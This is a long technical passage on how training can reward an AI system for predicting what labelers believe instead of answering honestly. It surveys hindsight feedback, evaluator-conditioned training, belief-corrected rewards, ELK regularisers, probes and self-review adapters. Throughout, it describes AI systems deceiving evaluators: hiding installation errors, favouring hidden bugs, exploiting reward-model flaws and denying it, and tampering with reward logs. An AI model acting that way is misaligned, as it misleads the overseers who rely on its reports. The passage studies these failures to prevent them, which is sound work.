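A labeler simulator is only as accurate as the labelers it simulates. Developers could give labelers more information to try to improve the labels, use labelers who make different mistakes, or keep the existing labels and correct for known mistakes. These remedies change different parts of the labeling graph.

### Better tools

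Suppose the company gives its engineer an analysis tool that catches half the subtle bugs (broken programs that pass their tests). The tool works from the execution trace, and the engineer always believes its report. This adds a route from the trace to the engineer's belief (X→report→B). Friedl and colleagues similarly treat Galle's telescope as an extra arrow into his decision node.

The effect on the score depends on whether the answerer can predict which bugs the tool will catch. If it can't, a broken program that passes the tests is equally likely to get either label, so answering honestly scores the same on average as going by the tests. But if the tool catches every memory error and misses every timing error, and the trace shows which kind of bug a program has, the answerer can match every label by saying "broken" about the memory errors and "sound" about the timing errors.

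| Subtle bugs the tool catches | Labels matched by an honest answerer | Labels matched by a labeler simulator | Facts matched by the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| half, at random | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| memory errors (half of them) but no timing errors | 95% | 100% | 95% |

In the last row, the tool has halved the penalty for honesty and made the simulator more accurate. It has also made the simulator harder to recognise, because the simulator now reads traces and contradicts the tests on about five programs in a hundred. Anyone who checked only those five would mistake it for an honest answerer.

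If the answerer can see the tool's report, it can match every label even when the tool catches bugs at random. The graph is then the original one with the report added to the shared evidence. Knowing the report and the test results blocks every path from the trace to the label, so the trace is nonrequisite again.

A tool helps only with the facts it can reveal. When the wind gauge jams in the weather example, Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers check answers about wind against a second station. No station measures sunshine, so a second station would not help with questions about sunshine. Friedl and colleagues expect that developers will never be able to observe every fact of interest. An engineer might ask whether a programmer put a bug in deliberately. If no test, trace or later event could settle that, the only route in the graph from the fact to the score still runs through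 somebody's opinion. An honest answer would have to come from habits learned on other questions, and correct labels on those questions don't guarantee honesty on this one.

### Labels that wait for the outcome

Some facts become obvious only later, so someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself can distort that prediction. *RLHS* distinguishes an interaction's *foresight value*, the benefit the user expects given what they believe after the conversation, from its *hindsight value*, the benefit predicted by a model of the world that doesn't depend on what the assistant said. Rating in hindsight removes the assistant's influence on the prediction and adds a path from the fact through its consequences to the label.

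Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so the method simulates them. A language model plays a customer who talks to a shopping assistant and decides what to buy. The evaluator compares assistants only after a second simulation shows how the purchase turned out. True utility was −1 if the product lacked a feature the customer needed, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. One version of Llama-2-7B ended training with a true utility of −0.71 when trained on immediate feedback and 0.18 when trained on feedback given after simulated outcomes.

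The human study had 200 participants and used a different model, Llama-3-8B.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once buyers knew what they had bought | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost equal, so a developer who collected only those would not have known which assistant was misleading people.

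The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate to remove the incentive to mislead. When the assistant's own small model simulated the outcomes, utility still reached 0.12. The simulation's errors did not depend on what the assistant had told the customer, so the assistant could not gain by encouraging them. But the score is only as accurate as the simulation. The shopping experiments used a table of every product's true features, and the company has no such table for subtle bugs. A model that could simulate whether a program will crash would already contain the knowledge the developers want to elicit, and they would need some reason to trust its simulations.

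Real outcomes avoid this problem but can introduce another. In the human study, participants who bought nothing learned nothing more. Suppose the company ships only the programs the answerer calls sound, and that 80% of programs with a subtle bug crash within a year of shipping. The engineer labels a program "broken" if it crashes, and otherwise relies on the test results.

| Answer about a program with a subtle bug | Matches the label if only "sound" programs ship | Matches the label if the company runs every program |
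|---|---|---|
| "broken" | 0% | 80% |
| "sound" | 20% | 20% |

Under the first policy, when the answerer honestly calls a program broken, the company doesn't run it, so no crash occurs to confirm the answer. Outcome labels favour honesty only if the company also runs the programs the answerer called broken, perhaps on an isolated machine.

Some consequences also arrive too late. *RLHS* includes a bound on the error from observing only N steps of the future. The difference in value between two courses of events is off by at most

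γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the rate at which the user discounts the future and r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards at any step. If γ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, the bound is 9 with no hindsight, about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. It shrinks because distant harms count for little in the user's utility, and they may still be common. The score for a factual answer has no such discount. If a bug first shows itself after 13 months, the label after 12 is simply wrong.

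A script could score answers against the crash log instead of relying on the engineer. The fact would then affect the score without passing through the engineer's beliefs, but the log would become worth controlling. Bengio, Cohen, Fornasiere and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that the computer holding a system's rewards is part of the world the system acts in. They argue that, under mild assumptions, the policy with the highest long-term reward tampers with the reward mechanism. They compare this to a bear that performs tricks for fish as a cub and takes the fish from its trainer once grown. An answerer that can only say "sound" or "broken" has little opportunity to alter the log, but one that also operates the company's computers may have a path from its decisions to the log, and therefore a control incentive on it.

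### Telling the answerer who is judging

Several labelers help if they make different mistakes. If three engineers each have an independent 60% chance of catching a subtle bug, a majority catches it 65% of the time. But if each has a 40% chance, a majority catches it only 35% of the time. Voting makes no difference if every engineer relies on the same test suite. An answerer that has no information about who will judge it already scores highest by matching the most common label, so voting increases that answer's advantage without changing which answer is best.

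Harris and colleagues use differences between evaluators in another way. In their method, Evaluation-Conditioned Training, every training prompt describes the evaluator whose standards determine the feedback. When people use the model, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any described in training. This adds a node J for the judge to the graph, with arrows to the belief and the answer. The way beliefs form now varies between prompts, and each prompt gives the answerer information about that variation.

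The method makes no attempt to stop the answerer simulating its labelers. To score well with many different judges, the answerer has to learn how each of them would judge. For an ideal judge, the label is always the fact, so

P(L = y | Q, X, H, J = ideal) = P(Y = y | Q, X, H),

and a perfect simulation of that judge would be honest. The difficulty is that no ideal judge labels anything in training. What the answerer does when the prompt describes one depends on how it generalises.

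In one experiment, Harris and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political articles written from four editorial positions, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, with each prompt naming the position. At test time, the prompt named an unbiased evaluator, which had never appeared in training. An automated grader compared the model's responses to 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair taking opposite sides of a topic.

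| Version of the model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| trained without evaluator descriptions | 49.8% |
| trained with descriptions assigned at random | 49.4% |
| trained with correct descriptions | 64.8% |
| not trained on the biased articles | 82.0% |

The correct descriptions restored a little under half of what was lost through the biased training. Harris and colleagues call the result directional, because the grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the training articles.

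The other experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the addition task with suggestible evaluators. When the prompt described an evaluator with 0% suggestibility, average accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5% for models trained without descriptions and 48.4% for models trained with shuffled ones. Wrongful agreement rose with the suggestibility given in the description, so the successful models were using the description.

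Neither experiment required a model to go beyond the best judge it had seen. An unbiased editor lies between the progressive and conservative ones, so the model could interpolate. In the addition task, the reward came from the true sum, and rejecting a wrong answer earned more reward than accepting it whenever the stated suggestibility was below about 67%. Training covered levels from 33% to 100%, so the truthful answer already earned more reward on about half the prompts, and the model only had to keep giving it at 0%.

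Questions about subtle bugs would be a harder test. Suppose the company employs engineers at three levels, and the prompt says who will label each program. Of every ten subtle bugs, the junior engineer catches none, the senior engineer catches five, and the expert catches those five and three more, leaving two that are too subtle for anyone to catch.

| Judge described in the prompt | Subtle bugs called "broken", out of ten |
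|---|---|
| junior engineer | 0 |
| senior engineer | 5 |
| expert | 8 |
| ideal judge, if the answerer extrapolates to the facts | 10 |
| ideal judge, if it extrapolates to the best engineer it knows | 8 |

Both kinds of extrapolation fit all the training labels. Every engineer labels the last two bugs "sound", so training never rewards the answerer for saying otherwise. The two extrapolations differ on only two programs in a hundred here, but the difference could be large for newer code in which most bugs are that subtle. Developers could learn something by leaving the expert out of training and then asking for the expert's verdicts. An answerer that found the three extra bugs would have gone one step beyond its labelers. This would be encouraging, but the answerer might have learned what experts notice from other sources, and its success would not show that it would also report the last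 two bugs.

Harris and colleagues discuss a related objection, that a model might use the description only to work out which real evaluation process it is facing, and disregard a description of a judge who could not exist. They are uncertain, but expect models to take such descriptions somewhat seriously, since even a hypothetical standard gives some information about the evaluation. They also accept that developers may describe their evaluators wrongly, but argue that it is easier to describe feedback accurately than to give exactly the feedback one wants. That seems true of known weaknesses, such as an engineer who never looks beyond the tests, but an engineer's unknown blind spots would be missing from the description too.

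### Correcting for what the labeler believed

Developers can account for the labelers' mistakes when they turn feedback into a reward, instead of telling the answerer about its labelers. This changes only the score, not the belief or the label.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* also works out how much such a correction can achieve. An evaluator with a partial view sees two sets of observations, o and o′, and says which is better. Let G(s) be the true value of a course of events s, and b(s | o) the probability the evaluator assigns to s after seeing o. The evaluator's estimate is

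Ĝ(o) = Σ_s b(s | o) · G(s),

and the model assumes that the evaluator prefers o to o′ with probability σ(β(Ĝ(o) − Ĝ(o′))). Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and β measures how consistently the evaluator chooses. Ordinary RLHF takes these choices as judgements of what really happened. If the developers know b, they can instead look for a value function G that would lead somebody with those beliefs to make those choices.

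Even with unlimited data, there may be many such functions. Adding a function G′ to G changes none of the choices if the evaluator's estimate of G′ is zero for every possible observation. The paper defines the *ambiguity* as the set of every such G′ that some reward function could produce. No learning method can distinguish G from G + G′ without further assumptions.

The program example shows how harmful this can be if the system writes the programs. An engineer who sees a program pass assigns probability 6/7 to its being sound and 1/7 to its having a hidden bug. Programs that fail are worth 0.

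| Possible values | Sound program | Program with a hidden bug | Engineer's estimate after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| what the engineer wants | 1 | −1 | 5/7 |
| a set that fits the feedback equally well | 0 | 5 | 5/7 |

A system that adopted the second set would try to write programs with hidden bugs. The paper's example is an agent that installs software and can hide the error messages. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent hid errors, so feedback reveals only the average value of the two cases, and the inferred reward may favour hiding them.

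The paper tested the correction in two simple simulated installation tasks, each under two settings. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. The corrected method, which accounts for the evaluator's beliefs, found it in three of the four cases, although the paper attributes one of those successes to luck because the ambiguity remained. The simulated evaluator's beliefs were known exactly, but a real person's would not be. The paper also proves that if there is no ambiguity, a slightly wrong model of the evaluator's beliefs leads to only slightly wrong values.

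*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an evaluator's beliefs in terms of *features*, the higher-level properties the evaluator cares about, because people don't assign probabilities to whole sequences of events. In an early robotics experiment, a simulated hand hovered in front of a ball, and evaluators watching a video thought it had grasped the ball. A developer who knew that the evaluators believed this could attribute their approval to grasping rather than hovering.

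A course of events s has true feature strengths λ(s), and an evaluator who sees o believes the strengths are ε(o). If R lists how much the evaluator values each feature, the true value and the feedback are

G(s) = ⟨λ(s), R⟩ and G_O(o) = ⟨ε(o), R⟩,

where the angle brackets mean multiplying each feature's strength by its value and adding up the results. Lang and Forré prove that the feedback determines G if every λ(s) is a weighted sum of the believed strengths ε(o).

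In the program example, let the features be "sound" and "has a hidden bug". A pass produces the belief (6/7, 1/7) and a failure produces (0, 0). No multiple of these gives a program that is certainly sound, (1, 0), which is why the feedback was ambiguous. Now show the engineer one program along with proof that it has a hidden bug. This produces the belief (0, 1), and

(1, 0) = 7/6 · (6/7, 1/7) − 1/6 · (0, 1).

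The value of a sound program is therefore 7/6 of the engineer's rating of a pass minus 1/6 of the rating of a proven bug, or 7/6 · 5/7 − 1/6 · (−1) = 1. A few cases that evaluators understand can reveal what they want, even if they misjudge other cases.

But to reward the system for writing sound programs, the developers also need λ, which gives the true features of each program. For most of their analysis, Lang and Forré assume that λ is known. That assumption is too strong for a question answerer, because people ask it whether a program has a hidden bug, and λ would already contain the answer. Lang and Forré propose adapting large pretrained models to supply a suitable set of features, which would work if a linear map could translate the model's features into the human's in a way that fits the human's beliefs. *When Your AIs Deceive You* suggests that evaluators could question the system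 about what they can't see, and acknowledges that this is close to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

### When a correction can make honesty pay

Neither paper considers labels on factual questions, but a similar correction sometimes works for them. When the engineer learned the truth about a random 30% of programs and went by the tests for the rest, an answerer that went by the tests scored higher than an honest one. The developers could give w points instead of 1 for matching the label "broken" on a program that passes the tests. If the trace of such a program shows a fault, "broken" then earns 0.3w on average and "sound" earns 0.7. With w = 3, "broken" earns 0.9, so honesty becomes the best policy. "Sound" is still the best answer for programs with clean traces.

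More generally, let c be the chance that the engineer labels a subtly broken program "broken", and f the chance of the same label for a sound program that passes. Honesty is the best policy when

(1 − c)/c < w < (1 − f)/f.

Some weight satisfies this whenever c is greater than f. The engineer can miss most subtle bugs, as long as the engineer is more likely to label a passing program "broken" when it is broken than when it is sound. But the developers need a fair idea of c. If they chose w = 3 but the engineer caught only 20% of subtle bugs, "broken" would earn 0.6 and "sound" 0.8.

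In the original example, the engineer relies only on the tests, so c and f are both zero and no weight makes the correction work. No other score built from the answer, the label and the test results would work either, because the label adds no information about the fact beyond what the tests show. The correction can also fail when the engineer is right more often. With the tool that catches only memory errors, c is one half on average but zero for timing errors, and the answerer can tell timing errors from memory errors. Honesty scores higher only if c is greater than f for every kind of bug that the answerer can recognise from its inputs.

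### Treating a label as evidence

All these schemes still score the answer to a factual question against something a person said. A system could instead treat the label as one more observation to explain. It would learn to predict what the engineer will write and answer "is the program sound?" as a separate question about a variable that nobody has recorded. A label of "sound" would raise the probability that the program is sound, but a fault in the trace could outweigh the label.

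This approach would suit the kind of system that Bengio and colleagues call Scientist AI, which is non-agentic, meaning that it has no goals to pursue in the world. Friedl and colleagues cite it as a proposal for a system honest by design. Treating labels as evidence removes the direct penalty for honesty, because a false label no longer serves as the correct answer to the factual question. But the ambiguity remains, because two theories explain the company's records equally well.

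| Share of programs | Trace | Tests | Label | Fact if the engineer can be fooled | Fact if the trace can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | clean | pass | sound | sound | sound |
| 30% | fault | fail | broken | broken | broken |
| 10% | fault | pass | sound | broken | sound |

Under the second theory, the engineer is always right and one sound program in seven has a trace that seems to show a fault. Both theories predict the same traces, test results and labels, so no amount of such data would favour either. Confirming the facts for the first two rows wouldn't help, because the theories agree about those programs. The developers would need confirmed facts about some programs in the last row, or a system whose other knowledge of software makes the second theory implausible.

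Friedl and colleagues state in one sentence that their results also apply to non-agentic systems like Scientist AI. They are right that lacking goals doesn't protect a system, since their proofs require only a system that gives answers and a rule that scores them. But their result about predictable mistakes assumes that answers are scored by whether they match the evaluator's verdict, and Scientist AI would not learn about facts that way. Their result about correct feedback assumes that training favours neither honest nor simulating systems. That assumption would fail if the developers knew that their system started out strongly favouring the first theory in the table. The two theories still show that the difficulty remains, because something other than the labels has to favour the honest interpretation.

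Bengio and colleagues suggest a cautious way to use a system that can't settle such questions. Scientist AI would act as a guardrail, blocking an agent's action if any plausible interpretation of the safety rules gave the action too high a probability of breaking them. The company could extend this to theories about its engineers, and refuse to ship a program if any plausible theory gave it more than a 5% chance of being broken. The company would hold back every program in the last row. If the engineer had been right, the company would lose a seventh of its sound programs. The rule protects the company only if the system's plausible theories include one in which the engineer can be fooled in this way.

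## Can training favour honesty by looking at how the answer is computed?

On the filtered training set, which leaves out every broken program that passes its tests, the honest answerer and the labeler simulator give identical answers. A training method can favour one of them only by using something other than the answers, such as how the system computes them, what its architecture lets it use, or which rules networks tend to learn first. Friedl and colleagues' theorem does not rule out such methods, because it assumes that training favours neither answerer.

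Developers might not have to do anything special to favour honesty. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (Christiano, 2021) describes the hope that training on good data would find a simple way to put a system's picture of the world into words. But training may just as easily teach the system to predict people's answers, especially if its main task already involves predicting people.

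Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a penalty, or *regulariser*, to the training objective:

loss on the answers + λ · penalty.

If the labels contain no errors, the direct translator and the human simulator have the same loss, so training favours the one with the lower penalty. Christiano and colleagues test each penalty by looking for a case where it would favour the wrong reporter. They reject a proposal if they find even one coherent case, however unlikely, because they want a method that works whatever happens inside the network. A penalty that fails this test might still help in practice.

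### Simple answers and quick answers

A penalty on complexity seems to favour honesty, because a reporter that translates from the predictor needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, while one that simulates a person watching the vault's footage needs a complete model of how that person reasons.

The counterexample is a very large predictor. As it grows, the definitions get longer while the human's way of reasoning stays the same size. For example, a predictor that tracks individual atoms needs a complicated rule to say how many people are in a room. Christiano and colleagues concede that this example is unrealistic and that physics has only finite complexity, but they add that existing networks already look complicated enough to make translation difficult.

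In the program example, a complexity penalty would favour the simulator over the honest answerer. The simulator's whole rule is "say 'sound' if the tests pass", while the honest answerer has to interpret ten million lines of trace.

A penalty on computation time has the same problem here, but it works better in the vault example. There the predictor has already computed what will happen, so a translator can look up the result, while a simulator has to reason from the footage as a person would. This advantage might grow as the predictor becomes more capable. Similarly, an answerer that had already interpreted the trace for another task, such as repairing the program, could report a fault with little extra computation.

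The translator loses its advantage if the human's reasoning is easy on the training cases. Simulating that reasoning then takes a fixed amount of computation, while a translator for a predictor with 10¹³ variables may have to consult many of them. Harder training cases would help only if the translator could solve them with less computation than the simulator, and neither could solve some hard cases, such as an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a dataset that gives the translator a large enough advantage, and they found this proposal more promising than the one based on complexity.

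### Making honesty pay for itself

A capable system may need to add very little to its world model to get the simulator. Christiano's *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021) points out that a good model of the world already includes people, so a simulator only has to find where the model predicts a person's answer. An honest answerer also needs rules for expressing the model in words. In Christiano's illustration, the world model takes a trillion bits to specify. The simulator's rule adds 1,000 bits and the honest rules add 10,000, so a preference for short descriptions favours the simulator by 9,000 bits.

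His remedy is to train a network with two outputs, an honest answer and a prediction of the human's answer. Training fills in the facts about how people answer questions last, and only in ways that make the two outputs agree on questions people get right. Suppose that only one in 2^10,000 ways of filling in those facts would produce agreement. The requirement then supplies 10,000 bits that the network would otherwise have to specify, and the total cost is

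N + 11,000 − 10,000 = N + 1,000.

This total is the same as for the simulator alone. The honest rules add nothing to it because they describe how people use language, and the world model needs that information anyway.

To break the tie, Christiano adds a more careful labeling process, which might use extra recordings, several people and AI assistance. The training data include some questions where this process corrects the ordinary labels, so a simulator of the ordinary process no longer fits. A simulator of the careful process does fit, but if its rule takes 2,000 bits, it takes more bits to specify than the pair of outputs that includes the honest one. Christiano calls his assumptions "somewhat-heroic", and the assumption that the careful process's simulator takes more bits would fail in the program example. If the careful process is an engineer with an analysis tool, its simulator needs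 only the extra clause "unless the tool reports a fault".

*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up to work with Christiano, finds other ways to exploit the agreement requirement. A network could use its second output to check something else, such as whether its world model is free of contradictions. This also saves bits, and a simulator can benefit from it. If the honest answerer uses the same check, the savings may overlap with those from agreement, and it may no longer save enough bits to make up for those its rules require.

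Another version requires agreement on every question the human should be able to understand, including questions outside the training data. The easiest way to meet this requirement is to specify a human who understands nothing, because then it never applies. Doing so also saves no bits, so nothing offsets the bits needed to specify the honest rules. The post calls this the "rocks for brains" problem and considers it basically fatal to this version.

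### Penalising what comes after the fact

Another penalty comes close to forbidding the reporter from using the labeler's belief. The vault's predictor computes events roughly in order and produces the footage last. A translator can tell whether the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. A human simulator needs the complete footage, because a fake screen that a thief puts in front of the camera might tear an hour later and reveal the theft. Christiano and colleagues therefore let the reporter choose which of the predictor's internal results to use, and penalise it for all the computation needed to produce them. They also penalise the reporter's own computation, because otherwise it could avoid the first penalty by reading only the predictor's inputs and redoing the computation itself.

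In the labeling graph, the belief is downstream of both the fact and the test results (Y→H→B), so the penalty should discourage an answerer from using the belief. But the answerer normally receives the test results as an input, so it doesn't have to compute them, and the rule "say 'sound' if the tests pass" still requires the least computation.

The penalty is more likely to work if the answerer judges programs before the tests run. Suppose finding out whether a program is faulty takes 10 units of computation, predicting the test results takes 5 more, and predicting the engineer's opinion takes 1 more. Then an honest answerer uses 10 units and a labeler simulator uses 16.

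An answerer that uses less computation could still get the hard cases wrong. For 20% of the training programs, a configuration file switches off the tests that might have failed. The answerer can read this file using 1 unit of computation. If the tests are off, the program will pass and the engineer will believe it is sound, so the answerer can say "sound" without looking for a fault. It can look for one only when the tests are on.

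| Answerer | Cost with tests on (80%) | Cost with tests off (20%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| honest | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| predicts the tests, then the engineer's opinion | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| reads the file, then looks for a fault if necessary | 11 | 1 | 9 |

All three answerers match every label in the filtered training set, so the penalty selects the one that reads the file first. After deployment, it will call any broken program sound if that program's tests are off. The penalty fails because the belief has causes other than the fact, and the answerer can learn about some of those causes before it learns the fact.

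Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample of the same kind. A competent robber tampers with the camera first and decides later whether to steal the diamond. Once the robber has tampered with the camera, it is certain that nobody will believe the diamond is gone, but not yet certain whether it will be stolen. The reporter that uses the least computation stops as soon as it can show either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think it is.

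Developers could instead try to keep the system from learning anything about its labelers. Christiano considers this in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* and expects it to fail, because anything people have made reveals something about how they think, and the training answers reveal how people model the world. He also distrusts any safety method that depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated system. In the program example, hiding information about engineers would achieve nothing, because following the tests requires no information about them.

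### Comparing answers across systems and cases

A translator is specific to one predictor. It might detect the diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would produce nonsense with a different predictor. A human simulator needs only the footage, so it works with any predictor that represents footage in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose penalising a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with.

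A simulator could avoid the penalty by memorising what its own predictor looks like and giving nonsensical answers whenever it is attached to a different one. It would have a lot to memorise if the predictor had a long description, but even a large predictor can have a short description. A model of physics, for example, may cover an enormous number of atoms while applying the same few laws to all of them. Christiano and colleagues still see significant promise in the penalty when the reporter is much simpler than the predictor.

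The last proposal is to look for inconsistent answers across similar cases. Suppose two programs contain the same bug, and the only difference is that one has a test that catches it. A labeler simulator outputs "broken" for the program with that test and "sound" for the other. An engineer who compared the answers could see that something was wrong without already knowing about the bug.

Training against such inconsistencies would reward an answerer for looking consistent, which may be possible without being honest. In this example, the answerer could judge each program by every test the engineer might think of adding. It would treat the two programs alike, but would still say "sound" when a bug was too subtle for any of those tests. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some such strategy always exists, since otherwise the consistency checks would be enough to establish the truth. But finding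 one might take more computation than answering honestly, and they describe their argument against the proposal as far from watertight.

None of the penalties worked in every case they considered, but they doubted there was any fundamental obstacle. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists that works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

### Reading internal states

Developers could also search the system's activations for what it knows and ignore what it says. Its statements may not reflect what it knows, even if it has no reason to deceive anyone. According to a LessWrong review of work by Burns, Ye and colleagues, a language model will deny something it knows when a denial is the more probable text. For example, it could claim in Danish that it doesn't speak Danish.

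In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed a way to find a model's latent knowledge without labels. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early results as showing that models represent the truth internally even when their outputs are unreliable. Mallen and colleagues (2023) then studied "quirky" models and found that linear probes could recover correct answers from activations when the models' outputs were wrong.

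A probe trained on labels can still learn to detect what an engineer would conclude instead of whether the program is sound, because both fit the labels in the filtered set equally well. A method without labels can't copy a labeler's mistakes directly, but it has to recognise truth by some other property, such as the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. An engineer's opinions usually have this property too, since an engineer who believes that a program is sound also believes that it isn't broken.

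*Activation oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, December 2025) are language models trained to explain another model's activations in words. An oracle is itself a question answerer, and the activations are its private evidence. If its training explanations come from people who judge by other evidence, the labeling graph applies to it too. It could learn to report either what the activations represent or what those people would expect them to represent. Training can distinguish the two only if it includes activations whose content the developers know independently.

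If developers add a probe's reading to the reward, the answerer's internal states affect its score. Training can then raise the score by changing how the network represents a fault, without changing its answers about faults. A probe that developers use only for inspection doesn't create this pressure.

### A second persona that reviews the answer

Dietz and colleagues train a model to review its own answers by adding a small set of weights, called a LoRA adapter. The adapter stays off while the model answers a user, so training it can't change the answers. After the model answers, they switch the adapter on and insert a prompt asking for an honest review, which the model ends with "PASS" or "FAIL".

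Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, writes the training reviews. It first writes each task with two sets of instructions, one neutral and one designed to provoke misconduct such as flattery. The model under study responds, and Claude reviews the responses with access to the instructions that produced them. Filtering left 28,321 examples from six models, covering 11 kinds of misconduct.

The main test used a version of Llama-3.3-70B from an auditing exercise Anthropic devised. Its developers had trained it to exploit invented flaws in a reward model, such as higher scores for irrelevant population figures, and to deny doing so. Dietz and colleagues tested reviewers on a set of responses, half of which exploited a flaw.

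| Reviewer | Exploitative responses caught | Clean responses passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| the model itself, without the adapter | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| ordinary Llama, reading the responses | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| adapter on throughout the review, trained on ordinary Llama's responses | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| adapter on throughout the review, trained on the model's own responses | 96.3% | 95.6% | 96.0% |
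| adapter on only after the response, trained on ordinary Llama's responses | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |
| adapter on only after the response, trained on the model's own responses | 96.6% | 78.0% | 87.3% |

The paper's abstract compares two different measures, 96% and a baseline near 0%. The model that denied everything caught no exploitative responses, yet it scored 50% on average because it passed all the clean ones. Some of the flaws were also visible from outside, since ordinary Llama caught almost half of the exploitative responses. The improvement from 72% to 96% is a fairer measure of what the method adds. Dietz and colleagues trained each version once and reported the best of two to four review prompts.

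Which internal states the reviewer uses also matters. In the last two rows, it works from the activations that produced the answer. In the more accurate versions, the model rereads the answer with the adapter on, which changes the activations slightly. The best results may therefore depend more on what the model's weights contain than on a record of how it chose the answer. Dietz and colleagues found that the reviewer could sometimes list the flaws when they activated it in an empty conversation, which fits this explanation.

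Dietz and colleagues recognise that the reviewer might succeed by simulating the labeler. They write that this would be the easiest strategy if the training reviews could have come from somebody who saw only the answer, so they let Claude see both sets of instructions. In the labeling graph, this gives the labeler more information, which makes the labels more accurate, but the reviewer might still learn to predict what this better-informed labeler would say.

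The auditing test provides some evidence against simple imitation. The reviewer often named the invented flaws, though none of its training examples contained them. A reviewer that only predicted how the answer would look to an outsider couldn't have done this, but one that had learned to predict how it would look to a very well-informed outsider might have, and the test can't distinguish that from honesty. Dietz and colleagues accept that the reviewer relies partly on superficial cues. Some reviews also described an exploit accurately and then returned "PASS" on the grounds that it was legitimate.

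Training on some kinds of misconduct also helped the reviewer detect others. With Qwen3-14B, the reviewer was right 93.9% of the time on topics from its training and 90.6% on new ones, while a linear probe scored 88.2% and 81.0%. But reviewers detected fabricated statistics very poorly without specific training. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may fabricate a figure without representing it as false, in which case it has no hidden knowledge for a reviewer to reveal.

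### Does the answerer have a belief to report?

Friedl and colleagues define honesty by the answerer's own model of the world, so an answerer without such a model is neither honest nor dishonest under their definition. They note that philosophers have no agreed theory of belief. *Representationalist* theories identify beliefs with internal representations, while *dispositionalist* theories define them by how a system tends to behave. Friedl and colleagues cite Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann in connection with two objections to relying on AI beliefs: the systems may have no beliefs that anyone can interpret, and attributing beliefs to them risks anthropomorphism. But they also cite Herrmann and Levinstein for the point that, under many theories, some AI systems could have beliefs.

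The program example shows why interpretation is difficult. A network might contain one feature that tracks faults in the trace, another that tracks test results and a third that tracks what people usually say about such programs. A probe might read any of these, so finding one doesn't establish that it is the network's belief about the program. It would help to change each feature and see what else changes. If changing the first feature also changed whether the system tried to repair the program, that would be a good reason to treat the feature as a belief about faults.

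The same behaviour can fit several beliefs. For example, an answerer might call every passing program sound, even if the trace shows a fault. It is dishonest if it trusts the trace but aims to match the label, and honest but mistaken if it regards traces as meaningless and aims to report the facts. Telling it that the labelers have changed could distinguish these cases, unless it follows a fixed rule. Its answers would then give no grounds for attributing either belief.

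Christiano and colleagues list features that together would make a strong case that a system knows a fact, though they don't define knowledge. The fact must matter to the system's training loss, and some feature of its computation must track the fact and reduce the loss because it does so. An answerer trained only on the engineer's labels would not meet this standard. Training doesn't reward it for working out whether the program is really sound, because the trace can't raise its score. Any latent knowledge about subtle bugs would have to come from elsewhere, such as earlier training or a second task in which bugs matter. In the vault example, the second task is predicting the footage.

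### When the system and the labeler use different concepts

So far the answerer and the engineer have both had a concept of a sound program. Friedl and colleagues assume such shared concepts, and also that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. They acknowledge that more advanced systems may have different concepts from humans, and ask what an honest answer would mean if a question referred to nothing in the system's model.

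If the answerer's concepts differ from the labeler's, it has to learn how they correspond to answer honestly. Suppose it represents programs as patterns of memory use and has no single variable for soundness. It then has to learn which patterns an engineer would count as a fault if the engineer understood them. Alternatively, it could use the patterns to predict the test results, and then predict what an engineer would infer from those results. This would let it answer every question in the engineer's terms without learning the correspondence, but it would be wrong whenever the tests mislead the engineer.

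Christiano warns in his post on hiding information that a system could translate through observations in this way, and that concealing facts about people wouldn't prevent it. The indirect route may also have the shorter description, because it uses only the system's predictions and the engineer's way of interpreting evidence, while the correspondence could be long and irregular. Penalizing complexity could then make the problem worse.

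Christiano and colleagues think messy mismatches between a system's concepts and people's are more likely than neat ones, such as a system thinking in atoms while people think in solid objects. A large language model may do some of its reasoning with concepts that have no short explanation in human terms. Christiano and colleagues limit their problem to questions with clear answers, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and argue that honest answers to such questions may be enough to judge whether a plan is safe. This limit excludes borderline cases, but the system still has to connect its own concepts to "diamond" and "room".

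Another proposal, *imitative generalization*, is to have people adopt the system's concepts. It searches for the changes to a person's model of the world that would most improve their predictions. Ideally, the changes would add knowledge about transistors, for example, and leave familiar concepts such as "diamond" and "robber" intact. But the model that predicts best may not contain those concepts. People who adopted it could predict the camera footage perfectly and still be unable to say whether the diamond was safe.
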